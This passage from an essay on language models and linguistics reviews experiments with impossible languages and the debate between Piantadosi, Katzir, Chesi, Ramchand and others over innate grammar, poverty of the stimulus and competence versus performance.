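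This count gives a tiny difference the same weight as a large one. Swapping two words at the start of a sentence leaves most of it unchanged, and Ziv and colleagues acknowledge that full reversal doesn't directly conflict with hierarchical structure. In the other four alterations, the real language was easier in 24 of 36 comparisons. The overall count hides these differences between the alterations, although excluding tests after seeing their results is not a fair way to reach a new verdict.

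The studies also divided text into different units. Kallini and colleagues rearranged tokens, so their shuffles could scatter the pieces of "bookshelf" across a sentence. Ziv and colleagues split text at spaces, which kept words whole and may have made their altered languages easier to learn. Ziv and colleagues also used different training settings, and they argue that a sound method shouldn't depend on such details. I agree, and the conflicting results suggest that whole-text perplexity is a poor way to distinguish possible languages from impossible ones.

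### Smaller changes to word order

Xu and colleagues altered English and Japanese in ways that keep phrases intact. Languages tend to put certain elements in matching orders. For example, a language that puts verbs before objects also tends to put prepositions before nouns. The researchers broke five of these matches, one at a time, in each language, then trained GPT-2 and a BERT-style model on 100 million words of each altered version.

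At the end of training, perplexity on the altered language differed significantly from perplexity on the real one in only one of ten cases, English with its verbs and objects swapped. This test was very strict, because with six pairs of models it could reach significance only if all six differed in the same direction. Over the whole of training, real English was significantly easier than all five altered versions, but real Japanese was not easier than any of its altered versions. When the models had to choose between two word orders, those trained on the real language were more accurate in all ten cases. These broader tests include the same models at each of 12 stages of training, so they overstate the amount of independent evidence.

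Xu and colleagues conclude that general biases may explain part of why languages prefer matching orders, since nobody designed transformers specifically for language. They warn that parsing mistakes could explain the effect instead. They used a program to find the phrases to swap, and when they checked the English verb-object swaps by hand, about a quarter were wrong.

Yang and colleagues reordered noun phrases to produce sentences like "She enjoyed books three the fantastically interesting a lot," an order that no known language uses. The altered languages had slightly lower perplexity than the real ones. Real languages have exceptions to their usual word order, such as "a beautiful five days," and the reordering removed them. Even English rearranged into its own most common order was easier to predict than real English.

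A more specific test, which measured how often each model preferred the word order it was trained on when comparing two versions of a sentence, gave a different result. Models trained on the real language did better than models trained on either of the two unattested orders in all four languages tested. A model can therefore have low perplexity but a weaker grasp of the rule in question.

### Larger models

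These experiments all used small models. In *Scaling Makes It Possible*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 14 billion parameters on about 10 million words of altered English. They report that large models can master impossible languages. The table shows how much higher each model's perplexity was on the altered language than on its baseline.

| Language | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2, 3 billion | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | Qwen2.5, 14 billion |
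| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random shuffle | 83.9% | 91.8% | 33.6% | 39.3% |
| Fixed shuffle | 58.3% | 36.6% | 21.8% | 17.0% |
| Even-odd shuffle | 30.3% | 15.0% | 13.3% | 10.1% |
| Partial reversal | 9.9% | 6.9% | 5.5% | 2.9% |
| Marker four words later | 32.9% | 13.2% | 2.2% | 1.2% |

Llama even did 0.5 percent better on fully reversed English than on the baseline. Jia and colleagues attribute such results to a shift from grammar to meaning as models grow. But they count a language as keeping its meaning if a fixed rule can turn it back into English, so they measure whether the English can be recovered rather than what the model understands.

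GPT-2 differs from the other models in both size and amount of earlier training, so comparing them cannot separate the two effects. Qwen2.5 had already trained on 18 trillion tokens and Llama 3.2 on 9 trillion. These models had already learned English and only needed to learn how the altered text differed from it, whereas a child acquiring a first language has no earlier language to build on. Within the Qwen family, where the amount of earlier training was the same, a model 28 times as large had modestly smaller gaps on every language except the random shuffle.

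The Qwen figures also look too low. On the random shuffle, the largest model had a perplexity of 3.44, or about 1.8 bits per token. That is roughly the number of bits needed to encode the word order of a seven-word sentence, without encoding which words it contains. The averages may include trivially predictable tokens, such as the padding added to short texts. If half the tokens were perfectly predictable, a real gap of 21 percent would appear as 10 percent. The trend within the Qwen family is therefore more reliable than the size of any gap.

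### A fair comparison

Hunter (2024), in *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones*, finds a more basic problem with the counted markers. The marker is next to the verb in the baseline but four words away in the unnatural language, so the two languages differ in distance as well as in counting. Structure dependence allows distant links, as long as phrases rather than a word count determine where they end.

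Hunter proposes comparing two rules that move the marker away from the verb. One puts it four words away, and the other puts it at the end of the verb's object.

| English sentence | Counting rule | Phrase rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| She cleans the old kitchen table | She clean the old kitchen table S | She clean the old kitchen table S |
| She cleans it with a big red brush | She clean it with a big S red brush | She clean it S with a big red brush |
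| She cleans the table that is wet | She clean the table that is S wet | She clean the table that is wet S |

Both rules are fixed and reversible, and both use the same words. Researchers would still need to choose sentences in which the marker is equally far from the verb on average, since "it S" is easier to learn than a link across five words. They would also need to measure predictions of the marker itself, because it barely affects perplexity over the whole text. The object is sometimes hard to identify, as in "look up the number," where linguists disagree about the structure. Hunter also suggests a second design, which starts the count where a word like "will" would stand.

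Kallini and Potts welcome these pairs as new test cases. A researcher could adapt the experiment with English questions by training a network only on sentences where the two rules agree, as in the first row of the table, and then testing it on sentences like those in the other two rows. Adults could learn from the same sentences, which would allow a direct comparison between people and models.

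## What the results imply about innate grammar

Even when an experiment gives a clear result, linguists disagree about what a network's success or failure implies about how children learn language. The psychologist Steven Piantadosi takes the boldest position in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language* (2024). He posted a first version online in 2023, and linguists began replying within months.

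1. Generative linguists held that nobody could learn a grammar from examples without built-in constraints on what a grammar can be.
2. Language models have no built-in island constraints, binding principles or phrase structure.
3. They have learned nearly all the grammar that linguists used those constraints to explain.
4. So a learner doesn't need the constraints.
5. The models also predict language better than any generative grammar does, so they are the better theory of it.

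Some linguists did make the claim in step 1, and some believed they had a proof. In 1967 E. Mark Gold imagined a learner who hears only grammatical sentences, in any order, and has to settle on the right language. Suppose the candidates are every finite set of sentences and one infinite language that contains them all. The learner must be willing to guess the infinite language in case it is the right one, but if the guess is wrong, no further sentence will reveal the mistake. Piantadosi points to a later result by Nick Chater and Paul Vitányi, in which a learner that prefers simple grammars can find the right one among all computable grammars. Their learner also hears only grammatical sentences, but the sentences occur with stable probabilities, so the absence of a sentence is evidence, as in the earlier comparison of grammars A and B.

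Most replies concentrate on step 3. Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023), in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, first object that children become fluent with several orders of magnitude less language. Katzir (2023), in *Why Large Language Models Are Poor Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, argues that a model of human learners should, at minimum, make the distinctions people make after the same amount of data. In April 2023, GPT-4 failed to do this even with far more data. Katzir's test sentence described a person with two joined clauses, "that Mary met" and "that John will talk to Ed about." Both clauses need a gap, but GPT-4 preferred a version that filled the second gap with "his new idea." Katzir adds that a later model's success would not affect the argument if that model needed still more text.

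### Whether a trained network is a theory

For step 5, Piantadosi compares training with the work of a physicist who doesn't know whether a force weakens with distance r or with its square. One equation can cover both possibilities:

F = α · (1/r) + (1 − α) · (1/r²)

If the force is 1 at a distance of 1 and 0.25 at a distance of 2, only α = 0 fits. The physicist has chosen the second theory by finding α. Piantadosi thinks that training a network likewise searches a huge space of theories and picks the one that predicts language best.

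Ramchand (2025), a generative linguist replying to Chesi, objects that the physicist put two theories into the equation beforehand. A neural network can approximate practically any relationship, and nobody can read a theory off its billions of settings afterward. According to *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (Suzuki and Sugawara, 2026), Kodner and colleagues make a similar complaint, comparing language models to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the planets' positions well by adding circles upon circles but did not explain why the planets move.

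Piantadosi agrees that nobody fully understands the trained networks, but he doubts that every phenomenon has an explanation people can grasp, because language may be as complicated as a stock price, which results from countless trades. I think both sides overstate their case. Researchers have found a feature for "plural" and a shared mechanism for filler-gap dependencies inside trained models, so the networks can be explained at least in part. But they made these discoveries by looking for categories that linguists had already described, so the findings give little support to the idea that the networks can replace linguistic theory.

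The two sides also draw opposite conclusions from the same facts. Chomsky holds that syntax is autonomous, in the sense that it can't be reduced to meaning or use. Piantadosi counts the models as evidence against this because their embeddings mix grammar with meaning. Ramchand counts them as evidence for it because text-only models learned syntax without access to the world, and most semanticists take meaning to be a relation between words and the world.

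### The case that models are irrelevant

In their 2023 newspaper essay, Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull acknowledged that language models are useful in some narrow domains, but wrote that they have "ineradicable defects" and differ profoundly from people in how they reason and use language. One of their examples was "John is too stubborn to talk to," which means that others can't talk to John, not that John won't talk to others. Piantadosi reports that models of the time already interpreted the sentence correctly.

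Bolhuis and colleagues make a more systematic case, which comes down to four steps.

1. Human language is a mental system that builds hierarchical structures, and those structures determine meaning.
2. Language models are probabilistic models of strings, like the Russian mathematician Andrey Markov's 1913 analysis of vowels and consonants in Pushkin.
3. They need vast amounts of text, don't go through the stages children go through, and learn impossible languages as easily as real ones.
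4. So they can't tell us anything about human language.

Earlier sections covered the amount of text, and the evidence on impossible languages is mixed. Bolhuis and colleagues also point to the stages children go through, noting that children sometimes use structures that adults around them never use. For example, some English-speaking children go through a period of asking questions like "What do you think what pigs eat?", which adults don't say but which resemble questions in some dialects of German. An inborn set of options would explain why a child's mistake matches another language's grammar. Networks also make mistakes during training, but a network would have to make these particular mistakes to be a convincing model of children.

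Katzir criticizes models for failing to learn a rule of English, while Bolhuis and colleagues criticize them for learning rules that no child can. These criticisms are compatible, since a learner with the wrong biases could do both. But neither establishes step 4, because a learner that differs from children in known ways can still show which parts of grammar can be learned from text.

### Learning from strings

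Step 2 is the heart of the argument. Futrell and Mahowald call it the "String Statistics Strawman" in their 2026 response to critics, and reconstruct it like this:

1. Language is a system that generates sentences from structural representations.
2. Language models, like Markov's, are statistical models trained on strings.
3. Since 1957, linguists have known that the statistics of strings can't characterize such a system.
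4. So language models don't model language in this sense.

The argument uses "statistics of strings" in two senses. Chomsky's 1957 objection applies to models that can only represent how often words follow one another. Today's models learn from strings, but that doesn't limit what they can represent. A very small grammar shows the difference. It has two rules, and uses each half of the time:

S → a S b

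S → a b

The grammar gives "ab" a probability of 1/2, "aabb" 1/4, "aaabbb" 1/8 and "aab" zero. It outputs only probabilities of strings, and a learner could estimate its two rule probabilities, each 1/2, by reading strings. Yet it is recursive and matches every "a" with a "b" at any depth, so a model can be both probabilistic and hierarchical. Futrell and Mahowald add that children also hear a stream of sound rather than trees, and nobody concludes from this that children can represent only sound.

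This removes an objection in principle, but it doesn't show that a particular network has learned the right structures. A transformer with a fixed number of layers couldn't match brackets at every depth the way this grammar does. The evidence that models do represent phrases has to come from probes and interventions. Ramchand accepts that evidence and thinks it vindicates Chomsky, because the models were trained only to predict words and had to go beyond word statistics and infer hidden syntactic structure to do it well.

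### What a working model can prove

Suzuki and Sugawara separate two conclusions someone might draw if a network without built-in grammar learned English perfectly. A "how-possibly" explanation shows one way a thing could happen, and a "how-actually" explanation identifies the mechanism that makes it happen. Their example of the first comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who placed two kinds of counters on a grid and moved any counter that had too few neighbors of its own kind. Even when the required share was only a third, the grid became segregated. The model doesn't explain how any real city became segregated, but it undermines the belief that only strong prejudice could cause segregation.

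A language model can likewise be a counterexample to claims about what learners must have, though how much it refutes depends on the claim.

| Claim | What would count against it | Present evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without built-in grammar, no amount of text is enough | A model that learned the grammar from text | Large models contradict the claim for most constructions tested |
| Without built-in grammar, the language a child hears is not enough | A model that learned the grammar from that much language | Small models do well on some islands but not on complicated questions |
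| Children have a built-in grammar | Evidence about children | Models can weaken arguments for the claim but can't refute it |

Chesi calls the first claim the strong version of the poverty of the stimulus and the second, roughly, the weak one. He advises generative linguists not to retreat to the weak version, because engineers may keep reducing how much text a model needs. In his view the strong version still stands, since models fail on subtle contrasts that every speaker knows. He reports that GPT-based models randomly accepted the Italian equivalent of "Which problem must the student describe it?", where a pronoun wrongly fills the gap. They also accepted a word meaning "ever" in a sentence with no negation to permit it. Even if such sentences made up only 0.1 percent of a test, Chesi would take failure on them to show that the model's success on ordinary questions did not come from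 the right generalization.

He is right that an average can hide a wrong rule. But the strong version is that *no* amount of text would be enough, and the failures of a few models can't establish that. The later successes of GPT-4 on parasitic gaps and GPT-5.4 on PoSH-Bench make this claim harder to defend.

Failures are generally weaker evidence than successes. One success refutes a claim that something is impossible, but a failure may be due to the network's design or training. Piantadosi therefore treats current models as a lower bound on what learners without built-in grammar can do.

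Children may have an inborn grammar even if learners can manage without one. It could have evolved because it made learning faster or more reliable. Chesi compares the models to wheels, which move things more efficiently than legs on a flat road but don't explain how people walk or climb stairs. Suzuki and Sugawara think Piantadosi mistakes a how-possibly explanation for a how-actually one, and that critics who call the models irrelevant make the opposite error of ignoring how-possibly explanations.

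Suzuki and Sugawara would accept a model as a how-actually explanation only if it took the same kind of input as people, predicted their behavior broadly, and had internal workings that corresponded to those of the brain. They think no current model qualifies. For example, Huang and colleagues found in 2024 that surprisal underestimates how much readers slow down at misleading sentences such as "The horse raced past the barn fell."

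The evidence from brains is also disputed. Piantadosi cites a 2021 study by Martin Schrimpf and colleagues in which transformers predicted nearly all the explainable variation in people's neural responses to sentences. But untrained transformers also did fairly well, and when Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues reanalyzed some of the data in 2024, they found that sentence length and the position of each word accounted for much of the transformers' success.

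### Whether learners need a restricted set of grammars

The traditional argument for hard limits on the grammars a learner can consider is that, without them, the learner will fit the data but generalize badly. Chomsky made a related point to the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, comparing language models to a physicist whose whole theory is "Anything goes," which covers every law of nature but also every impossible law.

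The earlier example of dots along a straight line also shows why flexibility doesn't have to ruin generalization. Put the dots at (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). All curves of the form

y = x + c · x(x − 1)(x − 2)

pass through them, whatever the value of c. They disagree elsewhere. At x = 3, the prediction is 3 if c is 0 and 33 if c is 5. A learner with a hard limit can only draw the straight line, where c is 0. A learner with a soft bias can draw any of these curves but pays a penalty that grows with c², so it also chooses the straight line. If a fourth dot then appears at (3, 4), the second learner can bend the curve to fit it, and the first can't.

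Models with far more adjustable numbers than data points can still predict well, although statisticians used to expect them to do badly because they also fit the random errors in the data. When curves are fitted to ten noisy measurements, predictions of new measurements first improve as the number of coefficients rises, then get worse, as statisticians expected. They are typically worst at about ten coefficients, where only one curve passes through every measurement, errors included. With far more than ten, many curves do, and a method that favors small coefficients can select a smooth one. The prediction error can then fall a second time, so researchers call the pattern double descent. Piantadosi cites a related finding that networks able to memorize random data can still generalize well when they learn from real data.

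Double descent applies less directly to the largest language models than this suggests. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 was trained on up to 15 trillion tokens, or almost 1,900 for each parameter, so it could not have memorized everything. Children are much closer to having too many coefficients for their data. In a discussion with the computer scientist Peter Norvig, Chomsky argued that no child could learn the values of 10⁹ parameters in a childhood of 10⁸ seconds, since that would mean setting ten every second. Piantadosi replies that a human brain has about 80 billion neurons with thousands of connections each, and that the 3 billion "letters" of the human genome can't specify them all. Learning must therefore affect many connections at once, as training does in a network, where one sentence can shift every weight.

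We can also express the difference between soft and hard limits in probabilities. Suppose a child starts out 99 percent sure of the phrase-based rule for questions and gives the leftmost-"is" rule 1 percent. If the child then hears an invented language whose sentences are each twice as probable under the leftmost rule, the odds after seven sentences are 128 to 99 in favor of that rule. A child with a hard limit would give the leftmost rule a probability of zero, and no number of sentences would change that. The two children would behave identically on ordinary English, so we can't tell from success with English which kind of bias a learner has.

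Jon Rawski and Jeffrey Heinz object that every learner has hard limits, since none can consider a grammar that no computer could compute. Futrell and Mahowald agree but call this trivial. They write that even specialists were surprised that a large network's biases within its space of possibilities matter more than the limits of that space.

### Patterns across languages

Hard limits were also meant to explain what languages have in common. Katzir considers this a central reason for believing in innate grammar, and it doesn't depend on how much text a model needs. One of his examples is about words like "every," "some" and "most." To check whether every boy smokes, you need to look only at the boys. This isn't so for "gleeb," a word Katzir invents. "Gleeb boys smoke" is true if there are more boys than smokers. Suppose there are five boys, two of whom smoke, and ten girls who smoke. The sentence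 is false, because there are five boys and twelve smokers. If all the girls quit, it becomes true, although nothing about the boys has changed. The meaning isn't hard to grasp, since the verb "outnumber" expresses it, but no known language has a word like "gleeb."

Katzir also notes that no known language lets "how" or "why" ask about something inside a relative clause. For example, "How did you know the man who broke the window?" can't be answered "with a hammer." He says nothing in the design of language models would lead us to expect such patterns.

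Piantadosi is skeptical of universals in general and cites a 2009 survey by Nicholas Evans and Stephen Levinson, who found exceptions to many proposed ones. Piantadosi and Edward Gibson calculated that a linguist would need about 500 independent languages to establish a universal, probably more than exist. A smaller sample could easily miss rare exceptions. If 1 percent of possible languages lacked some feature, a sample of 100 independent languages would have a 37 percent chance of containing no exception, compared with less than 1 percent for a sample of 500. Piantadosi also argues that weak biases can produce strong patterns, because each generation learns from the one before and small preferences accumulate.

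Katzir answers that Evans and Levinson don't discuss his examples, and that the studies Piantadosi cites on words like "every" don't derive the pattern from ease of learning or communication. I think this is the strongest part of Katzir's case. Language models haven't explained these patterns, and a model's success at learning English doesn't explain why "gleeb" should be missing from every language. But a pattern without an accepted explanation is not yet evidence for a particular inborn rule, and the rule would need an explanation too.

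### Competence and performance in a network

Fox and Katzir's objection about agreement errors is part of a wider argument that models have no competence separate from their performance. Katzir tests for this separation by checking whether a second chance corrects an error. People struggle with "The mouse that the cat that the dog painted taught sang," but given time they can work out that the mouse sang and the cat taught it. In 2023, GPT-3.5 called the sentence nonsensical, even after Katzir told it to think a bit longer. He concluded that the error came from its knowledge. GPT-4 generally interpreted such sentences correctly, so he couldn't use it for the demonstration.

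This is a fair test, but it doesn't support a general conclusion about networks. A transformer can do more computation if it writes out intermediate steps (as explained in the section on phrase structure), and many current models do this before they answer. If a model gets a sentence wrong when it answers immediately but right when it works through the sentence first, with the same weights both times, then its knowledge was adequate but its processing wasn't, which is a failure of performance by Katzir's own criterion.

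Katzir also argues that models can't separate what is likely from what is grammatical. He gave GPT-4 the opening "The little duck that met the horses with the blue spots yesterday" and asked whether "are" or "destroys" was the better next word. GPT-4 chose "are," which is common but ungrammatical here. These invented probabilities show how that could happen in a model that has learned agreement:

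| Verb | Singular, grammatical | Plural, ungrammatical | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| be | is: 0.02 | are: 0.004 | 5 to 1 |
| destroy | destroys: 0.00002 | destroy: 0.000001 | 20 to 1 |

"Are" is 200 times as probable as "destroys," but for each verb the singular form is more probable than the plural. Katzir's question compares different verbs and so mixes grammar with word frequency, whereas a minimal pair compares two forms of the same verb. Still, English speakers can reject "are" without being given a minimal pair, so the objection has some force against models that can't make the judgment directly.

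Katzir thinks children may use probability to choose a grammar, but that the grammar itself contains no probabilities, because linguists haven't found a rule of syntax that depends on how probable something is.

Chesi, who works in the same tradition, criticizes how generative linguists use the distinction. When speakers reject a sentence that a theory allows, the theorist can blame performance, which Chesi calls sweeping the dust under the carpet. He wants a theory that predicts both which sentences are grammatical and how hard each one is to process. Ramchand agrees that theories of competence have to be linked to what people do in real time. She writes that generative linguists have put much effort into arguing that they shouldn't have to make this link.

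### Asking a model about grammar

Some critics deny that models know grammar at all, citing tests that require a model to judge or analyze a sentence. Vittoria Dentella and colleagues reported in 2023 that three language models judged sentences inaccurately, gave unstable answers and were biased toward "yes."

A bias of this kind can hide a model's knowledge of grammar. Suppose a model outputs "yes" for 95 percent of grammatical sentences and 70 percent of ungrammatical ones. On a test with equal numbers of each, it scores (95 + 30)/2, or 62.5 percent, not far above guessing. Yet its answers clearly distinguish the two kinds of sentence, and comparing the probabilities it assigns to them might separate them much better.

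Jennifer Hu, Gary Lupyan and colleagues published a reply in 2024. *Large language models have learned to use language* (Lupyan, 2025) summarizes its result as showing that GPT-4 was better than people at judging whether sentences were grammatical by the accepted standard. This skill is impressive, but it is awkward evidence about human grammar because linguists normally define the grammatical sentences of a language as those its speakers accept. A model that matches the accepted standard more often than speakers do is judging sentences differently from them.

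Elliot Murphy, Dentella and colleagues set harder tasks in 2025, including one with the sentence about "glarts" described earlier. They also asked a model to draw a tree "in line with Minimalist syntax" for "The doctor the nurse the hospital had hired met John." Lupyan calls it absurd to conclude from a bad tree that a model lacks grammar, since a five-year-old who speaks well can't draw one either. The sentence also has no complete tree, because it has three subjects (the doctor, the nurse and the hospital) but only two verbs. Readers often overlook the missing verb in sentences like this. The best response would point it out, but that requires careful analysis, so the task tests something other than everyday command of English.

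Lupyan reports that base models, which have only been through pretraining, seem unable to label sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical, although the probabilities they assign distinguish the two. In preliminary tests, base models could write implausible sentences such as "A cat barks at the dog" but had trouble writing meaningless or ungrammatical ones on request. The ability appeared after further training on as few as 15,000 instructions and responses, none of which involved judging grammar. The extra training probably taught the models to apply what they had already learned.

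Newer models do better on such requests. When Piantadosi asked ChatGPT in early 2023 for ten sentences like "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously," its sentences had the right sequence of word categories but made fairly good sense, such as "Black shiny kangaroos hop playfully." Critics took this as a failure. In a later informal test, Lupyan asked people and GPT-5 for grammatical sentences that were as meaningless as possible. Raters found the two sets equally meaningless and couldn't reliably tell which sentences came from the model. One example was "Let velvet measure tomorrow with raisins." Together with Claude Opus 4.6's answer about "glarts," this result makes it hard to argue that current models can't analyze sentences explicitly. It is still unknown whether they use the same knowledge when they write.

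### Positions in between

Futrell and Mahowald reject both the claim that language models refute linguistics and the claim that they are irrelevant to it. Their original article presents a conversation between Norm, a formal linguist, and Claudette, who builds talking machines, and at the end the two have much to discuss. Rawski and Heinz were not convinced that this is a compromise, writing that "Claudette is inviting Norm for dinner, and Norm is on the menu."

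Futrell and Mahowald take a middle position on innateness. They say that the models' success is not an argument against inborn biases, some of which may be specific to language. They argue only against the view that such biases must be narrowly linguistic and absolute. They regard linguistic theory as the best available description of what speakers know, and think its concepts can be real without matching any single circuit. They borrow this idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who pointed out that we believe the moon isn't made of cheese without ever having thought about it. Belief is a useful concept even if no part of the brain stores that particular belief.

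Futrell and Mahowald are less even-handed about who should take credit. They argue that researchers in the 1980s who expected networks to learn language from its use can say they were right, but that generative linguists can't, because nobody built the models on generative theories. Chesi disagrees, as discussed in the section on design. In his closing reply, he denies that the models refute the generative approach, though he accepts much of Piantadosi's criticism of how generative linguists work.

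Ramchand thinks Piantadosi has refuted a view that few people hold. She knows hardly any working syntacticians who still believe that children are born with a template of grammatical rules. The more recent proposal is that people have an inborn capacity for recursion, from which hierarchical structure emerges during learning. This proposal is much harder to refute with a language model, but it also explains less. For example, it doesn't explain how children know that relative clauses are islands, and details like this made the original argument persuasive.

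### Evidence that would count against each position

Most participants have said, or at least implied, what would weaken their case.

| Position | What would count against it |
| --- | --- |
| Piantadosi: learners don't need innate grammatical constraints | Continued failure of models trained on child-sized data |
| Katzir: models are poor theories of human language | A model without linguistic biases that learns what children learn from the same amount of data, and an explanation of cross-linguistic patterns that needs no such biases |
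| Chesi: the strong poverty-of-the-stimulus argument stands | A model that matches speakers on rare, subtle contrasts |
| Bolhuis and colleagues: models say nothing about human language | No result from a probabilistic model, though children who learned rules based on word position would undermine a premise |
| Futrell and Mahowald: soft, general biases may be enough | Structures that no model can learn from human-scale data, or languages unlike English that networks can't learn at all |

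Futrell and Mahowald also name a result that would favor their opponents. If a network with minimal biases turned out to have learned the formal machinery that linguists propose, they would call it "a striking victory for generativism."

Piantadosi and Katzir both accept training on child-sized data as a test, though they disagree about almost everything else. Piantadosi predicted that models would pass it after "small architectural tweaks." So far, design changes have greatly improved general grammar scores in BabyLM, but Yang and colleagues' transformers did not learn the rule for complicated questions.
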